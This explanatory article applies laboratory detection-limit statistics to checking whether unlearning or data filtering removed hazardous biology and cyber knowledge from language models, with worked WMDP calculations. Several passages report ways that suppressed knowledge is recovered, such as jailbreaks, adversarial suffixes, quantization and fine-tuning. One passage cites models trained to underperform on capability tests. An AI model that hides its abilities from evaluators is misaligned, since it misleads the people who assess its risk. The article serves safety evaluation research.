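# Detection limits for verifying that dangerous capabilities were removed from AI models

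## What it means to say that a capability has been removed

Large language models learn from text that includes material on pathogens, toxic chemicals and ways of breaking into computers. Developers who do not want a model to pass this knowledge on can try to remove it after training, which is called unlearning, or they can keep the text out of the training data, which is called pretraining data filtering. They then test the model to find out whether the knowledge is gone. Every such test has a detection limit, the smallest amount of leftover knowledge that it will reliably find. The term comes from analytical chemistry, where "none found" means only that the sample holds less than the limit.

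In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an openly available language model. The model's score on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. On a matching set about cyberattacks, its score fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, barely changed, from 58.1% to 57.1%.

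Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish this model for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after such a release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the threshold for concern should be lower in tests before an open release than in tests of a model that stays on its developer's servers. It is unclear whether 31.2% is low enough. The model answered about 79 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly than guessing would yield on average. Those 79 may reflect biology knowledge the model retains, or they may come from questions whose right answer a test-taker can spot without knowing any biology. Even a score of exactly 25%, the average from guessing, would not settle what the developer means by "gone".

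### How knowledge gets into a model and how developers take it out

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them. During pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. An algorithm measures the error in each prediction, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Whatever the model has learned about viruses lies somewhere in the weights, in a form that nobody can simply read off. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on selected material, for instance to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

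Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. The developer assembles a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set, which represents the knowledge to keep. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the text in the forget set less likely. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the wording in a forget set is unrelated to the target knowledge, and that making all of it less likely harms the model in general. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where L is the loss on each set and α is the weight given to the retain set.

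Li and colleagues used a different method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which alters the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text pushes the activations at one layer towards a large, randomly chosen pattern, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then receive noise instead of information about biology. The damage extends somewhat beyond the target. Zephyr-7B lost about five points on MMLU's college biology questions, but dropped from 52.4% to 25.9% on its introductory virology questions. Because RMU changes the weights of only three layers, Li and colleagues conceded that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

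Filtering the training data avoids that worry, but it requires training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on a full collection of text and some on filtered versions. Their filter first flags every document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. A small classifier then checks the flagged documents and discards those that are actually about the subject. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

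The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The main drawback is that a developer must choose the forbidden subjects before training begins and cannot apply the method to an existing model. A filtered model may also still have learned some of the forbidden material, because filters miss things. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it.

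### The WMDP benchmark

The questions in the opening case come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from descriptions of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

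The questions are a proxy because a public list of questions about the most dangerous steps in building a weapon would help an attacker. The experts instead asked about knowledge that comes before those steps, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. They also took out questions they judged too sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed questions, all on biology, as a private test, and found that Zephyr-7B scored about the same on them as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge of the same kind, at least for one model and one method.

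A model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, is weak evidence about the harm it could enable. Each question asks the model to recognise an answer among four, whereas an attacker needs a model that can produce answers, connect them and find the mistake when an experiment fails. The attacker also needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score highly without being able to combine what it knows, but they hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that misuse would require. Much of the field has adopted this interpretation of low scores. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), for example, treats lower accuracy on WMDP as a sign of stronger forgetting and reports a result close to chance as a success.

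### Four claims that go by the name of removal

When a developer says that a capability is gone, the statement can mean at least four things, and different observations would refute them.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The model does not show the capability in ordinary use | A plain question that draws a correct hazardous answer |
| No prompt brings it out | One prompt, however contrived, that draws out the knowledge without supplying it |
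| The weights do not contain it | Any procedure that recovers the knowledge from the weights without putting it there |
| It cannot be regained cheaply | Retraining that restores it for less than a stated budget |

A low WMDP score is most directly evidence about ordinary use, but it covers only a small part of that use. People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and the standard test consists entirely of them. It presents each question once, in a fixed format, and records which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability.

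The claim about prompts is far more demanding, because it covers every possible prompt and a single success disproves it. Li and colleagues tried an automated attack on Yi-34B, a larger model, with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack appends a string of odd-looking text to the question and keeps changing the string until the model complies. It succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps, whereas the model was still producing gibberish at step 2,500 after RMU. However, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites later work in which people got hazardous answers out of RMU models with handwritten jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

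A capability is suppressed, in the sense used here, when a model no longer shows it but the weights still hold it. The evidence conflicts on whether unlearning does more than this. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's activations, on a model treated with RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, so they concluded that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the treated model by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, as engineers often do to run models on cheaper hardware. Rounding can't teach a model biology, so any knowledge that reappears must have been in the weights all along, and the unlearning had only suppressed it.

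Li and colleagues reported that their own unlearning method failed to make the capability hard to regain. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts of the forget set, its score recovered. This result does not show whether the weights had kept the knowledge, because the model could have learned it again from those texts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires any worst-case assessment of models that anyone can download to include malicious fine-tuning.

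Three of the four claims can be ranked by strength. If the weights do not contain the knowledge, no prompt can bring it out unless the prompt itself contains it. If no prompt can bring it out, ordinary use will not either. The fourth claim, that the knowledge is hard to regain, does not fit into this order. A model that was never trained on a hazardous technique may learn it in an afternoon from a few public papers if its training covered the related biology well. Some defences also aim to make fine-tuning difficult, so knowledge could remain in the weights and still be hard to get back. A developer who wants to claim both that the knowledge is absent and that it is hard to regain has to test the two claims separately.

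The claim a developer needs depends on who might attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, and matches these levels to attackers with increasing access to the model. Suppression is enough against people who can only send ordinary prompts, but only true forgetting works against attackers who have the weights, and the survey describes it as an open problem. Li and colleagues, however, designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before deploying a model. Deeb and Roger accept that removal is more than safety strictly requires, since knowledge that is hard enough to reach might do no harm. They aim for removal anyway because developers find it hard to judge how well a model resists jailbreaks and tend to overestimate it.

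### Removal as the absence of information

Deeb and Roger define precisely what it means to remove a fact from a model's weights. Their definition is the basis for an experiment in which they retrained unlearned models on some facts and tested them on others. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose one model is trained in our world and another in a world where the organization was founded in 1949 and every text gives that year, and the same unlearning method is then applied to both. The two sets of weights may still differ because training involves chance, but if the method removes the fact, no difference between them should depend on the year.

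In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, θ stands for the weights after training and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Two equally likely years leave one bit of uncertainty. At I = 0, a person who holds the weights, unlimited computing power and every conceivable method of analysis can do no better than toss a coin.

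The definition also allows for degrees of removal. If someone can use the weights to pick the right year three times out of four, at least 0.19 bits remain. But an attacker who does no better than chance has shown only that one method of attack does not work. The weights may still contain the whole bit, and a better method could recover it.

Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Without this restriction, every removal method would fail the test for any fact that a model can work out from knowledge it is supposed to keep, because the mutual information would stay above zero. For example, a model with a rough idea of what the World Health Organization is can rule out that the organization is a million years old. Nobody wants to remove that general knowledge, so the weights contain some information about the founding date even after perfect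 removal.

The definition fits arbitrary details well, such as which of several mutations had a certain effect, but it does not fit skills, so it leaves out a good part of what makes a model dangerous. Deeb and Roger say their approach cannot evaluate a capability like coding, where each piece helps with the next. They had to prune even WMDP before using it, because some of its questions test skills and others draw on the same piece of information.

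### Removing data and removing a concept

The two-world thought experiment compares an unlearned model with the model that training would have produced under other conditions. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been using the word "unlearning" for two different comparisons of this kind. In what they call untraining, the goal is a model like the one that would have resulted from training on everything except the forget set, which suits a person who wants a company to delete their records. In the other, the goal is a model like one that never saw any example of the concept, including examples outside the forget set. They reserve the word "unlearning" for this wider task and count the removal of dangerous knowledge as a case of it.

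Removing the influence of particular training documents can leave a capability intact. Suppose that a model learned virology from ten thousand papers and the forget set holds fifty of them. A model trained without those fifty would know virology almost as well, so untraining may correctly change almost nothing. A privacy test that looks for traces of particular documents could then find none, even though the model still knows virology. Triantafillou and colleagues warn against using such tests as evidence of safety. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) classes WMDP as a test of concept removal and places TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies, closer to data deletion.

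For dangerous knowledge, then, the right standard of comparison is a model that was never trained on the subject. Such a model is hard to obtain because nobody can list every passage that teaches a little hazardous biology. Qiu and colleagues note that retraining a large model without such passages is generally infeasible, especially for outside auditors who cannot see the training data. For very general abilities, a model to compare against may not exist. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of detecting edges in images, which a network can learn from almost any pictures, so there is no particular part of the data to leave out. The ability to plan a long experiment seems similarly hard to trace to particular data.

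So the developer with the treated Zephyr-7B usually has no such model to compare it with and has to rely on its scores. The weights may still contain some hazardous knowledge, a residual capability of unknown size. The developer needs to know how large it could be in a model that still scores 31.2%, or even 25%.

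## How laboratories define a detection limit, and how the definition carries over

A chemist who looks for a trace of poison and finds none has the same problem as the developer with the treated Zephyr-7B. Instruments often show a small reading on a sample that contains none of the substance, because electronic noise, impure reagents and similar molecules can produce a signal. *Standardization of molecular monitoring of CML* reports on twelve laboratories that monitor chronic myeloid leukaemia by looking for the gene that marks the disease. Nearly all of them ran samples without the gene 120 times. In nine laboratories, at least 95% of these runs read zero. In the other three, 95% of the runs read no higher than 0.41, 2.35 and 2.57 copies of the gene, respectively. A reading of two copies would therefore count as a detection in ten of the laboratories and as background in the other two.

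A sample can also contain a little of the substance and give a reading no higher than a sample that contains none. Currie (1995) states in *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities*, which sets out the recommendations of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), that a result of "not detected" does not demonstrate absence, and that a laboratory should report its estimated value, with the uncertainty, instead of "zero".

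### The decision level and the detection limit

Lloyd Currie had worked out the theory behind this advice in a short 1968 paper on measuring radioactivity. He worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose account of the paper, *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, describes the confusion he found. Currie applied eight common definitions of the detection limit to one simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly 1,000.

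Currie's remedy was to separate two quantities. The decision level, which he called the critical level, is the reading above which a laboratory reports a detection. The detection limit is the smallest true amount that will reliably produce a reading above the decision level. A laboratory uses the decision level to judge a result it already has, and it can work out the detection limit beforehand to see whether the method is good enough for the job.

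The decision level limits false positives, where the laboratory reports a substance that is not there, and the detection limit also accounts for false negatives, where it misses a substance that is there. Currie allowed a 5% rate for each error. If blank readings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, small amounts of the substance do not change this spread, and the laboratory knows the blank's average from long experience, then the decision level is 1.645σ above that average and the detection limit is 3.29σ above it. If the laboratory has only one blank reading to subtract from each sample reading, the noise in the blank adds to the noise in the sample, and both distances grow by a factor of √2, to 2.33σ and 4.65σ.

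An older rule, still in use, sets both the decision threshold and the detection limit at 3σ. *Determination of X-ray detection limit and applications in perovskite X-ray detectors* (Pan, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) gives the resulting error rates as 0.13% for false positives and 50% for false negatives. The false negative rate is so high because a sample whose true content is exactly at the threshold reads below it, and is missed, half the time.

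Neither quantity determines how small a detection limit needs to be. Currie illustrated this with an imaginary network of instruments that measure radon gas as a sign of coming earthquakes. Someone must first decide how much loss society can accept, and use that to set the largest earthquake the network may miss. Relating that earthquake to an instrument reading then takes two calibrations, one between the reading and the amount of radon and another between the amount of radon and the size of the earthquake. A developer who tests a model for hazardous knowledge similarly needs to relate the test score to the knowledge in the model, and that knowledge to possible harm.

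### The formulas that clinical laboratories use

Medical laboratories follow a guideline known as EP17, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, summarise its two main formulas:

LoB = mean(blank) + 1.645 · SD(blank)

LoD = LoB + 1.645 · SD(low-concentration sample)

SD is the standard deviation of repeated measurements. The limit of blank (LoB) corresponds to Currie's decision level, except that Currie measured his level from the average blank, while the LoB includes that average. The 1.645 in the first formula controls false positives, since only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The 1.645 in the second formula controls false negatives by placing the limit of detection (LoD) far enough above the LoB that only 5% of readings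 from a sample at the LoD fall below the LoB.

The second formula requires measurements of samples that contain a small, known amount of the substance. Many laboratories have instead measured only a blank, about 20 times, and added two standard deviations to the mean. Armbruster and Pry quote an earlier verdict on this method: "It defines only the ability to measure nothing". Blank readings provide no evidence that a small amount of the substance raises the reading at all, and readings of a low-concentration sample may scatter more widely than readings of a blank. A limit based on blanks alone is therefore likely to be too low. To check for this, EP17 has the laboratory measure samples at its provisional LoD. If more than 5% of the readings fall below the LoB, the laboratory must try again with a higher concentration.

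A manufacturer establishing these limits should take about 60 measurements of blanks and 60 of low-concentration samples, using at least two instruments and at least two batches of reagent. A laboratory that only checks the manufacturer's figures needs only 20. The blank should also resemble the samples the test will be used on. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* describes a test for a molecule from the tuberculosis bacterium. The test's developers used sputum without the molecule as their blank and measured it 120 times over three days, using two machines and two batches of reagent.

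Both formulas assume a normal distribution, but blank readings often don't follow one. Many instruments never report values below zero, for example, so readings pile up at zero. EP17 then uses ranks instead of the formula. The laboratory sorts its N blank readings from lowest to highest and takes the value at position 0.95 × N + 0.5. With 60 readings this is position 57.5, halfway between the 57th and 58th readings. *Analytical performance of reagent for assaying tau protein in human plasma* uses this method for a protein measured in connection with neurodegenerative disease, and reports an LoB of 0.01 picograms per millilitre. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs many readings because only the few highest ones determine the result.

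The limit of quantification (LoQ) is the smallest amount that a laboratory can measure with a stated precision. A common target is a coefficient of variation of 20%, meaning the standard deviation of repeated measurements is a fifth of their average. IUPAC's default is stricter, at 10%. The LoQ can equal the LoD but can't be lower, and sometimes a laboratory can't establish one. *Limit of Blank Variability as a Determinant of Analytical Sensitivity* reports an LoD of 0.22 copies per microlitre for one test for the bacterium *Chlamydia pneumoniae*. None of the low-concentration samples met the target of 25% variation, so the test had no LoQ and could detect the bacterium but not quantify it.

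### What the terms mean for a language model

Most of the vocabulary has a fairly natural counterpart in a test of a language model.

| In the laboratory | In a test of a model |
|---|---|
| Analyte, the substance sought | Residual capability |
| Sample | The model after unlearning or filtering |
| Blank | A model that lacks the targeted knowledge and is otherwise as similar as possible |
| Low-concentration sample | A model that holds a small, known amount of the knowledge |
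| Instrument | The questions, the prompt format, the scoring rule and everything else the tester does to get answers |
| Replicate | A repeat of the whole measurement, for instance on another blank trained in the same way |

The laboratory analogy is weakest for the analyte, the thing being measured. A chemist can weigh out a microgram of a protein and add it to a blank, but knowledge of virology has no such unit. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that people choose. One attempt at a common scale rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), this scale is valid only if the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for an AI. The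 paper cites a study that found little such connection across a broad range of economically relevant work. For residual knowledge, testers must use a cruder measure, such as the share of a given set of questions that the model can answer. A detection limit in that unit applies only to that set, so developers who use different questions cannot compare their limits the way laboratories can when they both report picograms per millilitre.

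Replicates raise a different difficulty, because an exam with 868 questions produces only one score for one model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, so the spread of results across questions indicates how much the score would change with another draw. That spread does not show how another blank would score, which is what a laboratory learns when it changes the batch of reagent. Asking every question ten times does not produce ten times as many observations either, because answers to the same question are not independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from many.

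Finally, unlike a blood sample, a model can be made to perform below its actual ability on a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to imitate the results of a weaker model, and argues that a test of behaviour can therefore show only the minimum a model is able to do. Unlearning that only suppresses knowledge can have a similar effect, without any intention to underperform. An LoD estimated from models that show their full ability does not apply to such models, and a longer exam will not reveal the difference if a model with plenty of knowledge scores exactly as a blank does.

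### A worked example for four-option questions

The calculation below, which is original to this reference, applies the EP17 formulas to a filtered version of the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The calculation assumes that the blank guesses on every question with a 25% chance of being right, and that its answers are independent. The 25% is probably too low for a real blank, since some right answers may still stand out by their wording, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

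If a model answers n questions independently and has a probability p of getting each one right, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For the blank this is √(0.25 × 0.75/868), or 1.47 percentage points. The limit of blank is therefore

LoB = 25% + 1.645 × 1.47% = 27.4%

The limit of detection is the true accuracy p at which 95% of scores lie above 27.4%. It solves

p − 1.645 · √(p(1−p)/868) = 0.274

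which gives p = 30.0%.

A correction for guessing turns this accuracy into an amount of knowledge. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its accuracy is then p = k + (1−k)g, and solving for k gives

k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

For p = 30.0% and g = 25%, k is about 6.6%. The test therefore has a 95% chance of detecting a model that knows about one answer in fifteen. A model that knows half as many has a roughly even chance of passing as a blank.

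The same steps give the limits for other test lengths. The full WMDP biology test has 1,273 questions, and the 157 in the table represents a much shorter exam. The last column gives the LoQ, which is the share k at which the standard deviation of the estimate is one fifth of k.

| Questions | LoB (score) | LoD (score) | LoD (items known) | LoQ at 20% variation (items known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
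| 157 | 30.7% | 37.0% | 16% | 26% |
| 868 | 27.4% | 30.0% | 6.6% | 11% |
| 1,273 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 5.5% | 8.7% |

The treated Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the full set, well above 27.0%. If 25% is the right figure for the blank, this counts as a detection, and the corrected residue is about 8.3% of the items. That is slightly below the LoQ, so the test can detect the residue but can't quite measure it to within 20%.

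Longer tests lower the detection limit slowly, because the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions. A tester would need about 36,000 questions to detect a model that knows 1% of the items. Writing them would take about $2 million if each question cost as much as one in WMDP.

The phrase "items known" can also be misleading, because the correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly among all four options. A model that can rule out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three scores 33.3% on average. The formula then gives a figure of 11% for items known, although the model knows none of the answers for certain. The figure is still useful for comparing tests of the same kind.

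Answers to related questions may not be independent, since one fact may answer several of them. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. The standard adjustment, which *GYROval* takes from survey research, multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. If the 868 questions came in groups of four, and one fact answered every question in a group, the LoD would rise only from 6.6% to about 7.5%. At such low levels of knowledge, most of the noise comes from guessing, and the guesses are still independent.

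The calculation also treats the blank as exactly known, which matters somewhat more. If the tester has a single blank model and estimates its average from the same 868 questions, the LoD rises to about 9%, for the same reason that Currie's factor grew from 3.29 to 4.65. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which cancels some of the noise when both tend to get the same questions right. This doesn't help with a blank that only guesses, because it is equally likely to get any question right.

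### What training seeds and prompt wording add

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and often the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these choices. Two models that differ only in their seed can score differently, which the worked example ignores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with seven billion parameters that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the models averaged 25.9%, close to guessing, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Independent guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.37 points. If seeds add this little variation to the blank's scores, the LoB for 868 questions rises from 27.4% to about 27.5%.

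Scores may vary much more among models with some knowledge of the subject than among blanks. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) points out that scores near 25% on four-option tests look steadier than scores near 50% for purely mathematical reasons. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a larger effect in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), when they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times with different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had spent several weeks building new training sets in response to differences smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst of these runs. If models with a little residual knowledge varied as much, while blanks stayed steady, the LoD for 868 questions would double to about 13.5%.

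That is only an illustration, because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Currie says it takes about 50 observations to know a standard deviation to within 10%. But there is direct evidence that the seed affects unlearning results. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on copies of a small Llama model trained from five different seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results for single seeds covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes.

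A developer who releases one particular model doesn't need to average over seeds, because only those weights will be used. Seeds do matter for the comparison models, because a single blank may happen to score unusually high or low, and a single low-knowledge model may be unusually easy to detect. Training a large model 60 times to satisfy EP17 is hardly affordable, which is one reason to calculate the spread from theory, as in the worked example. However, theory covers only the noise from guessing and from the choice of questions, not the variation between seeds.

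The wording of the test can shift scores by far more than any of these effects. Madaan and colleagues gave their ten models MMLU in two formats: the usual lettered one, and one that leaves out the list of options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. The average score was 25.9% in the first format and 37.5% in the second. Some of the gap may come from answers that are more natural as text. Even so, a tester who used only the lettered format could easily have mistaken these models for blanks.

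The scoring rule matters just as much for models after unlearning. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports three accuracies on the WMDP biology questions for a single model treated with RMU:

- 14% when the tester counts correct answers in the text that the model writes, and treats unusable replies as wrong
- 39% among the 37% of questions to which it gave a usable reply
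- 30% when the tester looks at the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers and disregards what it writes

With a limit of blank of 27.0%, this model would pass under one rule and fail under the other two. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found a similar split after fine-tuning unlearned models to bring the knowledge back. Accuracy returned to its original level when the researchers scored the answer letters, but not when they scored the answer text.

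Adding questions does not help here, because a format that lowers every score by ten points does so however long the exam is. Currie likewise warns that repeating a chemical measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. For comparisons between laboratories, he cites the statistician W. J. Youden's recommendation to vary every factor that might influence the result, so that hidden biases show up as spread. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) does something similar with six versions of the prompt for multiple-choice questions about forgotten material. One version tells the model to choose "I don't know" if it is not confident. A blank that follows this instruction would score close to zero, so a tester who compared its result with 25% would be using the wrong limit. Each format therefore needs its own blank, just as each of the twelve leukaemia laboratories had to measure its own background.

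## What a model that never had the knowledge would score

The worked example for four-option questions assumed that a blank guesses blindly and scores 25%. But even the most strictly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance* scored 39.91% on the WMDP biology questions.

### The filtered models and their scores

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, included far more academic text and many worked questions and answers. For the strongly filtered model, they used only the blocklist in both stages. For the weakly filtered model, they added the classifier during annealing, which cut the share of annealing documents discarded from about 9% to 5%. They also trained an unfiltered model with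 the same design on the same amount of text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well these questions can be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When three larger models were given the four options but not the question, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 179 if their successes had been unrelated. O'Brien and colleagues classed those 405 as shortcut questions and the other 868 as robust.

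| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 questions without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |

The last column comes from a cloze test, which omits the list of options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer, corrected for length. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "Both A and D" among the answers. Differences of half a point in the table mean little, since the paper elsewhere reports a different score, 35.37%, for the strongly filtered model on the robust questions.

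A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed examples of exams along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents that they had screened with the blocklist. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the weakly filtered model gained 1.96, so lack of practice does not explain the gap between them. Because practice alone raised scores by about two points, a blank needs the same exam practice as the model under test, or the tester will mistake exam technique for knowledge of biology.

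### Where the filtered model's correct answers come from

On the 868 robust questions, the strongly filtered model answered about 84 more correctly than guessing would on average. It may have learned those answers from hazardous text that the filter missed. The blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but that set consisted mostly of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure what the filter missed in the real training text. They infer from the filtered models' low scores that it missed little. Those scores are fair evidence that the filter works, but the reasoning becomes circular if a tester then uses the same models to decide what counts as a low score.

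Even short passages may teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist does not flag documents with only one blocked term, so such passages could easily remain in the training data.

The model may also work out answers from the ordinary biology that the filter left in place. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this kind of substitution in chess. They let a model read whole games but never trained it to predict replies to check, when a player's king is under attack. The model put nearly half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the attack. But when only legal replies were compared, its top choice was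 the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance. A multiple-choice exam resembles this second measurement, because the model only has to pick the best of a few supplied answers. Such an exam may therefore credit a model that never had the knowledge with much of a skill it could not use unaided.

The same is true of larger models. Marosi and Antal trained a model with seven billion parameters on data in which text about the programming language Rust was cut to 3% of its usual share. The model still predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a comparable unfiltered model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million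 to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved on viral proteins 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, though the uncertainty range is wide (13% to 60%).

Some filtered models score near chance. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. The score of a model that never had the knowledge seems to depend on both the subject and the model's other capabilities, so a developer can't simply use another model's score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models recalled facts with no matching text in their training data. The proposed explanations were transfer from related facts and a general bias toward certain answers.

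Some shortcuts may remain, because a question counted as robust if even one of the three larger models missed it. Llama 3.3 70B answered 696 questions correctly in all, so 291 of its correct answers are still among the 868 robust questions, a score of 33.5% without seeing any of the questions. The same subtraction, which is this report's own, gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2 32B. Another model might score higher than these three, because the selection removed exactly the questions that all three answered correctly.

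The cloze test helps separate the explanations. On the robust questions, the strongly filtered model's lead over chance is 53% of the unfiltered model's lead. If leaked documents explained all of the filtered model's lead, it should keep roughly the same share when the answer options are removed and score about 31%. It scored 24.44%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Leaks therefore probably explain only a small part of the 34.68%. Most of it seems to depend on seeing the options, whether the model uses cues in their wording or rules some out with general biology.

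The source matters because testers should treat each of the three differently. If the model learned its answers from leaked papers, it is a contaminated blank, and any detection limit a tester derives from it is too high. Answers from ordinary biology belong in the background, because a developer who removes only the hazardous material will leave that biology in place. Answers from shortcuts belong there too, but only as far as the model under test can exploit the same shortcuts.

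### A worked example for two models

The next calculation is also original to this reference. It takes the strongly filtered model as the blank, with its 34.68% on 868 questions, and asks how much higher another model must score before the test reliably tells the two apart. The standard deviation of the blank's score is

√(0.3468 × 0.6532/868) = 1.62 percentage points

Both scores are uncertain, so Currie's larger factors apply. A difference counts as a detection if it exceeds 2.33 × 1.62 = 3.8 points, and the limit of detection is 4.65 × 1.62 = 7.5 points above the blank. The unfiltered model, which was trained on all the hazardous text, scores only 8.5 points above the blank. If scores rise in proportion to knowledge, a model must retain 88% of the knowledge that filtering removes before the test has a 95% chance of detecting it. A model that retains 44% is mistaken for a blank about half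 the time.

The table repeats the calculation for other comparisons. The last column gives the limit as a share of the gap between the blank and a model that has the knowledge.

| Test | Model with the knowledge | Gap (points) | Limit of detection (points) | Limit as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 868 robust questions | Unfiltered | 8.5 | 7.5 | 88% |
| The same, paired by question | Unfiltered | 8.5 | 5.3 | 62% |
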